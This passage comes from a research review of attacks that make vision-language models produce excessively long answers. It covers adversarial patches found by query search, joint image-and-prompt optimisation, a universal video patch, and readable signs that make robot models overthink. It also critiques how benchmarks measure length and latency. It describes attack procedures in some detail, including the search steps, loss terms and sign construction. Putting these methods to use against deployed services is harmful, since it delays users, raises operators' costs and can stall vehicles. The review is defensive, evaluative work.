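VLMInferSlow looks less impressive in later tests. In the Hidden Tail experiments on newer models, it roughly doubled output length at most, which is compatible with the original gains. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoPatch*, ran the attack on four open models, two of them newer than any in the original test, and found increases of only 14% to 32% on MS-COCO.

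The newer models explain at most part of the smaller effect, because the gain also fell on BLIP, from 72% to 14% on a larger version. Xing and colleagues confined every attack to 5% of the picture's area, whereas VLMInferSlow normally changes the whole picture, so the restriction probably weakened it a great deal. The restriction seems to have weakened Verbose Images too, which made BLIP's captions 32 times longer in the original experiments and only 4% longer here. VLMInferSlow's 21% gain on Qwen3-VL is about 84 extra tokens, but its 14% gain on BLIP is only about three.

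Wang and colleagues also tested the parts of their score separately on Flamingo. Rewarding length alone made answers 64% longer, rewarding the two parts that require probabilities made them 35% longer, and rewarding all three made them 128% longer. Length was therefore the most useful single signal, and anyone who receives the answer can measure it.

### Only the length of the answer

ChronoPatch uses no other signal. The attacker keeps the prompt fixed, changes part of the picture, and counts the tokens in each finished answer.

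The search begins with 100 candidates, each with one or more small patches of random colours. Most patches start near the centre of the picture. Together, a candidate's patches cover at most 5% of the picture, or about a 75-by-75 square in a picture of 336 by 336 pixels. After each round, the attacker keeps the 32 candidates that produce the longest answers. New candidates combine the colours and positions of two survivors, with small random changes or a patch from an archive of earlier successes. The search stops when an answer reaches the token limit, or after 500 rounds.

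The patch is conspicuous at first, so the attacker then tries to make it fainter. Let $M$ mark the patched area and $\Delta$ be the change to the picture. The refinement solves

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \|M \odot \Delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{length}(x + M \odot \Delta) \ge \tau$$

where $\tau$ is 1.3 or 2 times the normal length, depending on the model. The attacker blends the patch back towards the original picture until the answer is about to fall below $\tau$. From there, the attacker tries 128 random changes inside the patch and notes which ones keep the answer long enough. Averaging these results gives a direction in which to move, and the attacker repeats the process for up to 50 rounds. The test changes have to be larger when the patch is small. For a patch covering 5% of the picture, the attacker multiplies their initial size by $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5.

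Xing and colleagues used 1,000 MS-COCO pictures and greedy decoding. The limit was 512 tokens for BLIP and 1,024 for the others.

| Model | Tokens under attack | Increase in length | Increase in latency | Increase in GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 30 | 48% | 48% | 41% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 185 | 45% | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 938 | 133% | 142% | 130% |
| InternVL3-8B | 1,022 | 320% | 293% | 250% |

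The 48% increase for BLIP doesn't fit the paper's other figures, which imply a normal length of about 23 tokens and therefore an increase of about 32%. It is also unclear whether the output lengths were measured before or after the pictures were refined. An experiment on the search stage alone gives the same 938-token average for Qwen3-VL as the main results. If the main results come from that stage, the patches used were more visible than the refined ones that Xing and colleagues measured for visual similarity to the original.

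As controls, they applied Gaussian noise and JPEG compression, which changed the average length on MS-COCO by between −8% and +4%, so general damage to the picture doesn't explain the effect. But on Qwen3-VL, even a purely random search found a patch that made answers reach the token limit for 63% of pictures. Answers averaged 730 tokens with this patch, compared with about 400 for clean pictures. The full search reached the limit for 96% of pictures, so much of the effect on this model comes from trying many patches and keeping the best.

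On the two newer models, much of the extra text was repetition. The share of four-token sequences that repeated an earlier one rose from 0.4% to 30% on Qwen3-VL and from 8% to 66% on InternVL3. Greedy decoding with no repetition control makes models more likely to fall into such loops and stay in them. When Xing and colleagues added a penalty for repeated tokens, attacked answers became 45% shorter on Qwen3-VL and 66% shorter on InternVL3, though the penalty also changed most clean answers. Results from this setting may therefore overstate the attack's effect on a service that samples tokens or penalises repetition.

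Larger models took more queries to attack. With 500 queries, the search reached the limit for 92% of pictures on the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL but only 36% on the 32-billion-parameter version. The paper's figures for the total number of queries are hard to reconcile. In two experiments, the 8-billion-parameter version needed fewer than 1,000 queries on average to reach the limit. Elsewhere, Xing and colleagues write that stopping the search after 30,000 queries preserved 93% of the gain on Qwen3-VL.

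They also attacked three commercial services, with at most 500 queries each. Answers from ChatGPT-5 became 82% longer and took 2.25 times as long as usual. Answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview became 42% longer and took 1.82 times as long, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 38% longer and took 2.29 times as long.

This is evidence that an attacker can lengthen a commercial model's answers without seeing probabilities, but it's weaker than the evidence from open models. Xing and colleagues don't give the number of pictures, and they report no control with noise or random patches on these services. Answers can also vary between requests, so some patches may seem effective by chance. Pairing requests with clean and altered pictures helps to guard against this only if there were enough pairs. On Claude, response time also rose much more than length, although decoding time should grow roughly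 in proportion to the number of tokens. Network delays, other users' requests or processing not included in the token count may have contributed.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They mostly tested fixed decoding settings, the search uses a lot of resources for each picture, and people may notice the patch. Like Gao and colleagues, they suggest reusing each picture to make up for the resources used in the search.

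### Altering the prompt as well

An attacker who submits the request directly can also choose its wording. Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026) alter both the picture and the question in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*. They need gradients to construct the attack, but can then send the finished pair to another model.

The attack alternates between changing the image and changing the prompt. A gradient step changes the image within a limit of 8/255, mainly to make the end-of-sequence token less likely and to move the image's vectors away from those of the prompt. The model then answers, and the attacker splits the answer into short phrases and adds to the prompt the phrases that contain enough new words. The prompt can grow to 200 words. After 200 rounds, the attacker keeps the image and prompt that made the model use the most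 energy.

On five open models with a limit of 512 tokens, latency rose by a factor of 4 to 47, with the largest increase on BLIP-2, which normally answers in half a second. Altering both the picture and the prompt worked better than altering either one. Energy use on BLIP-2 rose 11-fold with only the picture altered, 20-fold with only the prompt altered and 35-fold with both. On Qwen2.5-VL, the corresponding factors were 3.9, 3.4 and 5.8. At most 2% of answers looped, meaning that they contained a long repeated block, according to the detector that Ni and colleagues used.

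To check whether any long prompt would have this effect, they wrote a neutral prompt of up to 200 words, which raised latency at most 2.4-fold. But this prompt tells the model that a simple description of the scene is enough and that nothing specific is required. A more relevant control would be a plain request for a very long description, since an attacker who can write the prompt could ask for one. Without that control, we can't tell how much the optimisation adds to what a user could get by asking.

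### One patch for any video

Attacking individual frames is harder with video models because they process only some of the frames and often average information across them, which can weaken a small perturbation. An attacker targeting a live camera also has no time to run a new search for every frame. *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes one patch in advance and places it in the same position in every frame, usually in a corner. Computing the patch requires full access to the model, but applying it to new videos requires no further gradients.

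They trained the patch for questions with short answers, such as whether a driver should take over from an automated car. One part of the loss makes the model likely to write a long, repetitive target text, with extra weight on the first few tokens. A second lowers the probability that the first token is "Yes", "No" or the end-of-sequence token. A third keeps the end-of-sequence token unlikely for several more positions. If the attack gets the model past its usual one-word answer, the repetition can sustain itself.

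Tang and colleagues report increases of more than 205-fold in tokens and more than 15-fold in latency, with a limit of 512 tokens. These figures differ partly because a model has to process the video before it writes anything. Let $F$ be this fixed time, $c$ the time per generated token, and $n$ and $n'$ the normal and attacked lengths. The latency multiple is then

$$\frac{F + c\,n'}{F + c\,n}$$

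which is always smaller than $n'/n$ when the answer grows longer. On driving videos, LLaVA-NeXT-Video normally wrote 28.4 tokens in 1.12 seconds, and the attack raised this to 333.5 tokens in 9.38 seconds. These averages imply a fixed time of about 0.35 seconds and 0.027 seconds per token. At those rates, going from 2 tokens to 410 would multiply the tokens by 205 but the time by only about 28. The gap grows with the share of time that goes to processing the video. Qwen3-VL took 0.16 seconds to write a two-token answer, most of which it probably spent on the video.

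The paper's averaging method may widen the gap further. The average length of LLaVA-NeXT-Video's answers increased about 12-fold, but the paper lists a token ratio of 67. Tang and colleagues probably calculated a ratio for each video and averaged those, which gives great weight to videos with very short normal answers. The paper lists a ratio of 5 for random noise on the same videos, even though noise raised the average length only from 28 to 31 tokens. The 12-fold increase is a better guide to the extra work and is much closer to the 8-fold increase in latency.

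The patch did outperform older image attacks by a wide margin. Tang and colleagues adapted Verbose Images and NICGSlowDown to video, and the resulting outputs averaged only 31 and 33 tokens on the same model.

### Signs that make a robot deliberate

An attacker can also slow a robot by placing readable text in front of its camera. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) studied this attack on models that select a vehicle's action from an image of the road. The attacker doesn't know the robot's prompt, doesn't have the model's weights, and doesn't try to hide the text.

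They began with sentences that seemed likely to require reasoning, including calculations, moral dilemmas and requests for an algorithm. They inserted each into a scene and compared the length of the model's answer with and without it. The sentence "A car accelerates from 0 to 25 m/s over 10 seconds" made the answer 4.25 times as long, and a request for pseudocode that decides when to brake made it about 6 times as long.

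A genetic algorithm then combined parts of successful sentences into longer signs. A typical sign contains a situation, a conflict, a demand for reasoning, a formatting rule and a request for a final action. Generating every answer in full would have taken too long, so Han and colleagues had the model write only the first 32 tokens. They scored these openings for words such as "analysis", "ethical" and "pseudocode", which had appeared more often at the start of long answers than of short ones. They fully tested only the best candidates. An attacker therefore needs a reference model whose answers they can read, and the finished sign may still fail on the robot's model.

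On 3,000 new road scenes and three models, every sign increased the average response time, and the strongest increased it 6.96-fold. Printed signs in front of a camera slowed responses by a factor of up to 4.74. Han and colleagues also compared their signs with random text and argue that arbitrary text doesn't reliably trigger long answers.

They call the effect overthinking, but some of it may be instruction following. A model that writes pseudocode because a sign asks for it is following an instruction from an untrusted source. But the sentence about acceleration contains no instruction and still lengthened the answer more than fourfold, so instruction following probably isn't the whole explanation.

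A length attack can delay a robot's decision by adding reasoning before the answer rather than repetition after it. If a model writes "brake" and then repeats a phrase 400 times, software can act on the first word and discard the rest. But if the model reasons for 400 tokens before deciding, the robot has nothing to act on until the end, and cutting the text short may leave it without a decision. If a sign made a model take seven seconds to decide instead of one, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel another 60 metres before receiving even a correct decision. A filter for repeated phrases may also miss this attack, because each sentence of the reasoning can be new and relevant to the sign.

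### From open models to commercial services

Ni and colleagues measured how well their attack transfers to a model the attacker hasn't studied. They sent the picture and prompt made on each open model, unchanged, to the other four. Latency rose 4.1-fold on average, and the attack kept about half the gain it had achieved with full access to the target.

Ni and colleagues then sent 500 attack pairs to each of two commercial interfaces, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. The median answer was only 7% longer than normal on Gemini and 12% longer on Qwen. Answers grew by more than 20% in 19% of cases on Gemini and 24% on Qwen. Some of these increases may be ordinary variation, because they don't report how often two answers to the same clean request differ by that much.

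| Attack | Target | Attacker's access to the target | Length compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoPatch | Four open models | Many queries | 1.5 to 4.2 times |
| ChronoPatch | Three commercial services | At most 500 queries each | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| Picture and prompt | Five open models | Gradients | 4.3 to 51 times |
| Picture and prompt | Open models not used to make the attack | None before the attack | 5.2 times on average |
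| Picture and prompt | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | None before the attack | 1.07 times (median) |
| Picture and prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None before the attack | 1.12 times (median) |

The transfer between open models may come more from the prompt than from the altered pixels. The prompt is ordinary text that any model can respond to, and Ni and colleagues tested the transfer of the prompt and picture together. When Wang and colleagues transferred pictures from older attacks without changing the prompt, the effect was small and sometimes negative.

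ChronoPatch lengthened Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's answers by 42%, and the joint attack lengthened them by 7%. ChronoPatch may have done better because it searched on Gemini itself, while Ni and colleagues sent pairs made on other models. The gap may also be smaller than it appears, because the 7% is a median over 500 cases and Xing and colleagues don't state how many pictures the 42% is based on.

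## What existing benchmarks measure and what they leave out

A robustness benchmark has five parts: the inputs, the threat model (what the attacker knows and may change), the attacks, the models under test and the score. Suppose a benchmark pairs 100 photographs with the question "What animal is this?" The attacker has the model's weights and a perturbation budget of 8/255, and searches for changes that make the answer wrong. The score is the share of answers that name the right animal, so extra text after the right answer does not affect it.

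To make this benchmark a good test of length attacks, the designer would have to change the attack as well as the score. If only the score changed, to the number of tokens, the attack would still search for wrong answers, so the benchmark would record only the extra length that errors happen to cause.

### Fixed pictures and fresh attacks

Some benchmarks consist of pictures that their designers have already altered, so everyone tests on the same files. Others consist of a procedure, and the tester attacks each model afresh. Let $c(f, x)$ be 1 if model $f$ answers correctly on picture $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Ideally, robust accuracy would count only the pictures on which no permitted change causes an error:

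$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} c(f,\, x+\delta)\Bigr]$$

A fixed set contains one change $\delta_0(x)$ for each picture, which the designer chose without regard to the model now under test. If these changes stay within the budget, then

$$R_{\text{fixed}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[c(f,\, x+\delta_0(x))\bigr] \ge R(f)$$

because the worst permitted change is at least as harmful as any particular one. A fixed set can therefore overstate robustness but never understate it, apart from sampling error. A fresh attack can overstate it too, since no search is sure to find the worst change, but it usually comes much closer.

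A benchmark of ready-made adversarial pictures can greatly overstate a model's robustness. Malik and colleagues crafted pictures on LLaVA with standard CLIP, and these barely affected the version with FARE. A benchmark made of those pictures would make the FARE version look almost immune, yet their strongest attack directly on that version removed most of its caption score.

Fixed image sets remain popular because they take little computation and can test models whose weights are private. They also give every model the same test. But developers can train on a published set, and a model that has learned to handle those images may still fail on new ones.

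### Accuracy on altered pictures

In an early study, *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attack on the vision encoder alone could defeat a whole multimodal model. CLIP-type encoders come with a matching text encoder, so a tester can measure how well a picture fits a phrase such as "a photo of a sheep" without running a language model. The attack makes the picture fit its correct description less well than the alternatives. Cui and colleagues used two versions of projected gradient descent, with caps of 8/255 and 0.2 (51/255) on the change to each colour value, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which limits the overall size of the change instead.

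One study generated new adversarial images for each type of encoder and tested LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. A caption counted as correct if its closest match among all the captions in the COCO dataset belonged to the right image. Ordinary projected gradient descent at 8/255 reduced the share of correct matches from 37% to 13% for LLaVA-1.5, from 32% to 1% for BLIP-2 and from 38% to 2% for InstructBLIP.

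Auto-PGD reduced CLIP's accuracy at matching pictures with captions to 4%, compared with 12% for ordinary projected gradient descent. But LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, was slightly more accurate under Auto-PGD, at 16% compared with 13%. The strongest attack on an encoder may therefore not be the strongest attack on the full model.

On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, Cui and colleagues report that the models' accuracy dropped by only 8.1%, while the encoders' accuracy on the attacked descriptions dropped by 99.7%. They suggest that the models' drop was small because the questions often concern something other than what the attack targeted, and because the text of the questions supplies useful context. Testing the same models without pictures would show how much the text contributes.

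This result depends heavily on the threat model. For ScienceQA, Cui and colleagues had LLaVA describe each picture in one sentence and then attacked that description, so the attacker didn't know the question. Malik and colleagues attacked the answers to particular questions and reduced LLaVA's accuracy to zero on other datasets. The apparent robustness that Cui and colleagues found is relevant when someone posts an altered picture online before anyone has asked about it, but it gives little reason to expect protection from an attacker who also writes the question.

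Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *B-AVIBench*, tested far more models and kinds of change. They began with 2,550 pairs of pictures and instructions from ten tasks, such as counting objects and reading text, and expanded them into about 316,000 inputs. Nearly half are ordinary corruptions, including blur, snow and JPEG compression. There are 19 kinds at three strengths, which gives $2{,}550 \times 19 \times 3 = 145{,}350$ inputs. The score is the average relative loss over the $M$ inputs in a task:

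$$\text{ASDR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}$$

where $S$ is the model's score on the task. All 14 open models lost less than 20% on average, and none of these corruptions involves an attacker who searches for a weakness.

For about 27,000 more inputs, Zhang, Shao and colleagues ran a new attack on each model using only the text of its answers. They added random noise and increased it over at most 100 queries until the task score for that answer reached zero. They then used the rest of a 1,500-query limit to make the change smaller while keeping the answer wrong. Their attack success rate is the share of inputs for which the noise stage succeeded. It averaged 50% and ranged from 14% for OpenFlamingo-V2 to 91% for MiniGPT-4.

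These rates aren't comparable with rates at 8/255 because the noise stage has no perturbation budget. The benchmark instead reports the Euclidean distance between the original and final pictures, which averaged 3.2 for the most effective way of shrinking the change. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of about 2 levels out of 255 in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Many of the successful attacks therefore ended with quite subtle changes, which the success rate alone doesn't show.

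MiniGPT-4 tied for first place on ordinary corruptions but came last on these attacks, perhaps partly because the search stops at the first wrong answer. If a model's answers vary randomly and are wrong 5% of the time on a clean picture, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. On visual perception tasks, the attack succeeded on MiniGPT-4 100% of the time, yet the final pictures were almost identical to the originals, with an average distance after refinement of 0.00 to two decimal places. The model was therefore probably either already wrong or inconsistent from one request to the next. Submitting each unaltered picture 100 times would separate such errors from the effect of an attack.

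Zhang, Shao and colleagues also altered the wording of instructions and asked questions meant to reveal social bias. They tested GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision only on the bias questions because they had limited access to them. The benchmark's image attacks therefore provide no evidence about commercial models.

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models, four of them commercial, for truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. The benchmark has 32 tasks and about 23,000 image-text pairs, but adversarial images are a small part of it. One captioning task uses 100 images altered to cause any error, and another uses 100 altered towards a chosen target. The first is scored by accuracy and attack success rate, the second by attack success rate alone.

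Zhang, Huang and colleagues made the 100 pictures with a transfer attack. They report that commercial models are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but that GPT-4V and Claude 3 were more trustworthy overall than the open models. With 100 pictures, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes MultiTrust-X, the benchmark's successor, which keeps the same five aspects. It defines robustness as consistency and resistance when inputs change, whether naturally or through an attack. That definition is broad enough to cover input changes that make an answer 50 times longer. But MultiTrust's listed robustness metrics are only accuracy, attack success rate and a grade from a GPT model, none of which directly measures length.

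### Harmful answers

Safety benchmarks define failure by the content of the answer. In *MM-SafetyBench* (2023), a model fails if it answers a harmful query instead of refusing. According to a comparison by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, the benchmark covers 13 scenarios with about 5,000 image-text pairs, and its original evaluation included 12 models.

*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more detailed scoring system to 17 models. It labels each case by risk scenario, severity of harm and how well the picture and text conceal the harmful intent. It then assesses whether the response is reliable, how much risk it creates and whether the model's defensive behaviour is coherent. This distinguishes a safe refusal from an answer that is harmless only because it makes no sense.

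Shi, Lyu and colleagues also compare models' written reasoning with their final answers, and conclude that safety training needs to take the reasoning into account. Reasoning also uses computation, which a test for harmful content does not measure. A model that reasons for 5,000 tokens before politely refusing would pass such a test. An evaluator who already collects the reasoning could count those tokens with almost no extra work.

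### Models that grade pictures

Companies and researchers increasingly use multimodal models as judges, for example to grade how well a generated picture matches its description or to decide whether it is safe to show. An attacker could alter a picture to get it a better score than it deserves. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RobustMLLMJudge to measure judges' vulnerability to such attacks. It includes 750 generated pictures for the quality task and two sets of unsafe pictures, one of 750 and one of 1,000, for the safety task.

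The benchmark covers 11 judging protocols of three kinds. Some ask the model a single question, such as "Does this figure show a dog on a beach?", and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. Others split the description into smaller questions and combine the answers. The rest ask the model to write a rating, sometimes with reasons. Wang, Pang and colleagues convert all scores to a 100-point scale and measure an attack by how many points it adds.

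One study adapted nine earlier methods, ranging from blur and black borders to gradient searches, and added a new, stronger attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For quality, this attack makes the model answer "Yes" to questions about details in the description and moves the model's hidden states towards those of high-scoring pictures. The target is a single token because longer strings are harder to control.

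The number of points added can be misleading because a judge that already gives 89 out of 100 can add at most 11. The last column below therefore divides the increase by the largest possible increase.

| Model used as judge | Protocol | Mark before | Mark after | Share of possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQAScore (one question) | 63.0 | 98.6 | 96% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DSG (several questions) | 87.4 | 98.1 | 85% |
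| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VIEScore (written rating) | 89.2 | 89.9 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VQAScore (one question) | 75.4 | 89.0 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DSG (several questions) | 82.4 | 96.6 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VIEScore (written rating) | 82.0 | 93.2 | 62% |

The attack uses questions derived from VQAScore and DSG, so VIEScore is a better test of whether it generalises. The attack generalised on Qwen2.5-VL but hardly at all on LLaVA.

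The safety results show another weakness in measuring an attack by how many points it adds. When Wang, Pang and colleagues used a brief prompt to ask for a safety rating, their attack raised Qwen2.5-VL's average rating for unsafe pictures from 28 to 83. LLaVA had already rated the unsafe pictures as mostly safe, so its average had little room to rise and went only from 78 to 80. That small increase is not evidence of robustness. A benchmark should report the judging model's accuracy on clean pictures alongside the change in rating.

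Wang, Pang and colleagues also claim that their attack works on commercial judges. Images crafted on Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the scores GPT-5 gave by 0.22, 0.70 and 0.02 points under three protocols. These increases are too small to support the claim without an estimate of ordinary variation, since random noise alone changed quality scores by up to 0.8 points in the tests on Qwen2.5-VL. The attack transferred better to larger models of the same family, adding between 3.6 and 11.4 points on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

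### How a longer answer changes the score

None of these scoring rules counts length itself as a failure, but length affects some of the scores indirectly. A multiple-choice test checks only for the chosen letter, so any text after it has no effect. Padding also has no effect on a search for the word "dog". A long, harmless answer fully passes a test of harmful content.

Padding an answer can lower its caption score, but the score doesn't show that padding was the cause. CIDEr, which Malik and colleagues use, represents a caption as a list of weighted word sequences and measures the angle between that list and the lists for captions written by people. In a simplified version where every word has the same weight and occurs once, an eight-word caption with the same words as the human caption would score 1. Adding 400 unrelated words would reduce the score to $\sqrt{8/408}$, or about 0.14, even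 though the caption still begins with a correct description. A badly misread picture can produce a similar score, so anyone who reads only the score would mistake a length attack for a perception attack.

A benchmark's instructions can also hide a weakness. Cui and colleagues asked LLaVA to name the main object "in a single word or phrase", and B-AVIBench's bias questions require a "yes" or "no". These instructions make scoring easier, but they also strongly favor short answers, so a model that does well on these tests might still write thousands of tokens when asked for an open description.

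*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI governance, defines adversarial vulnerability as something that can compromise a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability. It describes seven representative benchmarks for text, pictures and audio, and discusses measures of robust accuracy, attack success rate, truthfulness, refusals and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It recommends reporting performance on clean and attacked inputs, attack success rate and calibration. These recommended measures don't cover availability, even though the survey's definition includes it.

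### Evaluations built around cost

Simin Chen and colleagues presented NICGSlowDown as a way both to slow captioning models down and to evaluate their efficiency under attack. Later studies have mostly used it as a baseline for their own attacks.

RECITE, the attack that starts a loop by making the model repeat part of its answer, is closer to a test procedure for current models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues present it as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The tester alters ImageNet pictures for each model and checks whether the model is still repeating itself after 500 tokens. To save computation, the tester generates and measures full-length answers only for the pictures that pass this check.

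It reports output length, response time, GPU utilisation and memory use. The last two need careful reading:

| Model | Time per answer, normal | Time, attacked | GPU utilisation, normal | Utilisation, attacked | Memory use, normal | Memory use, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2.8 s | 87.6 s | 47.5% | 57.5% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 1.8 s | 96.1 s | 93.3% | 97.9% | 87.3% | 96.0% |
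| InstructBLIP-7B | 191 s | 1,155 s | 93.1% | 96.5% | 86.1% | 95.7% |

GPU utilisation is the share of time the GPU spends working, so it doesn't measure how long the work lasts. LLaVA's utilisation rose by less than 5 percentage points, but its GPU stayed busy for 55 times as long. The abstract reports a 20% increase in GPU utilisation and memory use, but the averages rose by about 6 percentage points each. Only the Qwen model's utilisation increased by about 20% in relative terms.

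Gao, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people and filters notice the attack. They showed 40 participants pictures altered by RECITE, by white noise and by compression, and asked which looked most like an attack. The participants picked RECITE 6.9% of the time, well below the one in three expected from guessing, so RECITE's changes were less conspicuous than the noise and compression in that test. Most benchmarks use a perturbation budget as a stand-in for visibility and don't test whether people notice the changes.

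The filter tests are less informative because both filters check the prompt's wording, which RECITE leaves unchanged. An operator would need to know whether a filter that checks images or output can detect the attack.

The clearest example of a benchmark for output length uses only text. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can send short prompts and read the answers. The attacker knows how the model splits text into tokens but has no access to its weights, gradients or token probabilities. The decoding settings and token limit stay fixed for each model, so that differences come from the prompts and random sampling.

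They compare two attackers. The first, EOGen, searches for three to seven ordinary English words that make the model write as much as possible. It keeps the best prompts, mixes pairs of them and replaces some words at random. Each prompt receives the reward

$$R = L - 2\ell - 5\,(B - i_{\text{end}})$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer, $\ell$ the length of the prompt, $B$ the token limit and $i_{\text{end}}$ the position of the end-of-sequence token. The last term disappears if the model never produces that token. With a limit of 1,000 and a five-word prompt of one token per word, an answer that runs to the limit earns 990. An answer that stops at token 200 earns $200 - 10 - 4{,}000 = -3{,}810$, so the search strongly favours prompts that prevent stopping.

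The second attacker, RL-GOAL, is a small neural network trained with reinforcement learning to write prompts meant to elicit answers of a target length. The target rises during training from about 2,000 tokens to as many as 16,000. RL-GOAL can use longer prompts than EOGen and needs many trial answers before it works well, so a fair comparison has to account for the amount of training.

The main score is the Over-Generation Factor, the number of tokens produced divided by the model's context window (the amount of text it is designed to handle at once). The second score is the share of attempts that reach a factor of at least 2. Phi-3, an open language model from Microsoft, was tested on both scores.

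| Attacker | Over-Generation Factor, mean ± standard deviation | Attempts with a factor of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EOGen | 1.39 ± 1.14 | 25.2% |
| RL-GOAL | 2.70 ± 1.43 | 64.3% |

With RL-GOAL, 46% of attempts ended only because they reached the token limit. The standard deviations are large, so the average alone is a poor guide to a single attempt. The share above 2 helps show how often the attack has a severe effect. Manu and colleagues also report how often the model stalls and how long it takes to respond.

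The Over-Generation Factor is easy to calculate but unsuitable for comparing how much computation an attack causes in different models. An answer of 8,000 tokens gives a factor of 2 for a model with a context window of 4,000 tokens and about 0.06 for one with a window of 128,000, even if the second model uses far more computation per token. The factor also has no benign baseline, unlike an amplification factor, which always compares the attacked answer with a normal one. A few words without a question give a text-completion model no obvious place to stop, so separating the attack's effect from the model's usual behaviour requires a comparison with random words.

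Manu and colleagues call their work an attack-side benchmark because it compares attackers rather than ranking models by robustness. Researchers could extend it to multimodal models by fixing the prompt and letting the attackers change the image. They would need to set a limit on how much the image may change, which a text benchmark doesn't need.

| Evaluation | What the tester changes | What it scores | Length, latency or energy among its scores? |
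|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Pictures, with budgets of 8/255 and 51/255 | Accuracy on labels, captions and questions | No |
| B-AVIBench | Pictures and instructions | Loss of task score, attack success rate, size of the change | No |
| MultiTrust | Pictures and text in 32 tasks | Accuracy, attack success rate, refusals, toxicity and others | No |
| MultiTrust-X | Pictures and text | Five aspects of trustworthiness | Not among the five aspects |
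| *MM-SafetyBench* | Pictures with harmful queries | Harmful answers | Not in its definition of failure |
| MME-Safety | Pictures and text with harmful intent | Reliability, risk and defensive behaviour | Not among these three measures |
| Malik and colleagues | Pictures, attacked afresh at 8/255 | Caption score and accuracy on questions | No |
| RobustMLLMJudge | Pictures submitted to a judge, at 8/255 | Increase in the judge's mark | No |
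| RECITE | Pictures, attacked afresh | Share of answers that loop | Length and latency |
| Over-generation benchmark | Short text prompts | Tokens relative to the context window | Length and latency |

### The missing standard for latency tests

Researchers reporting an attack on accuracy can state a perturbation budget of 8/255, full access to the model and the accuracy that remains, and other researchers will know roughly what the result means. Gu and colleagues find no equivalent for latency attacks. Papers on these attacks often leave the attacker's access, the budget or the target measure unclear, and they report seconds, operations, energy, frames per second and crash rates as if these were interchangeable.

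The length attacks described earlier fit this account. Their token limits mostly ranged from 512 to 2,048. Hidden Tail counted an attack as successful only when the answer reached the limit, and RECITE counted one as successful when the model was still looping after 500 tokens. ChronoPatch reported the average increase in length.

Gu and colleagues propose that every evaluation report five things:

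- **The threat model:** what the attacker can change, what they know, and how many queries or how large a perturbation they may use.
- **The cost:** a count that doesn't depend on the hardware, such as generated tokens, alongside any measured time.
- **The baseline:** the cost of normal inputs, and whether it is an average or a difficult case.
- **The effect on the system:** a missed deadline, for example, or a loss of service for other users.
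- **The defences:** whether the attack still works against a limit or monitor that operators already use.

A benchmark for attacks that slow a model down must measure whatever causes the extra computation. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with object detectors, which first propose many boxes around possible objects and then discard the overlapping ones. Attackers can slow a detector by making it propose thousands of boxes, but the number of boxes left at the end doesn't reflect most of the added computation. Hidden Tail creates the same problem for language models, since a benchmark that measures only the displayed text would miss nearly all of the extra tokens.

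Researchers can also bias a baseline by choosing normal answers for comparison according to how long the attacked answers became, because the attack then influences the baseline. Gu and colleagues recommend comparing each altered input with its own original, or fixing the comparison group in advance. They also warn against treating repeated timings of one picture as independent evidence. Running the same picture 100 times shows how much the hardware's speed varies, but not how the attack performs on other pictures.

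Few published latency attacks have been independently tested, and the existing tests give reason for caution. Gu and colleagues describe a study in which Monteuuis and colleagues re-tested four attacks on object detectors, using 15 models and 7 hardware platforms. The attacks didn't carry over between model versions or sizes, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model a system uses. For latency attacks on other kinds of models, Gu and colleagues found only isolated replication attempts, one of which couldn't reproduce the original sponge-example results.

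Poor transfer also limits the design of a benchmark for length attacks on multimodal models. The VLMInferSlow experiments showed that pictures made on one model may barely lengthen another model's answers. A fixed collection of such pictures would therefore make almost any new model look robust, even if a fresh attack could lengthen its answers. A useful benchmark would have to attack each model separately, with the same token limit, decoding settings, questions and search effort. It would report accuracy as well as length, so that readers could distinguish a correct answer with padding from a long answer about the wrong picture.

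## How the harm of a longer answer is measured and limited

An attack that makes a model produce extra tokens can delay the person who asked, cost the operator money or slow the service for other users. The size of each effect depends on the service as well as the model, so even an accurate count of the extra tokens doesn't show how much harm the attack does.

### The amplification factor

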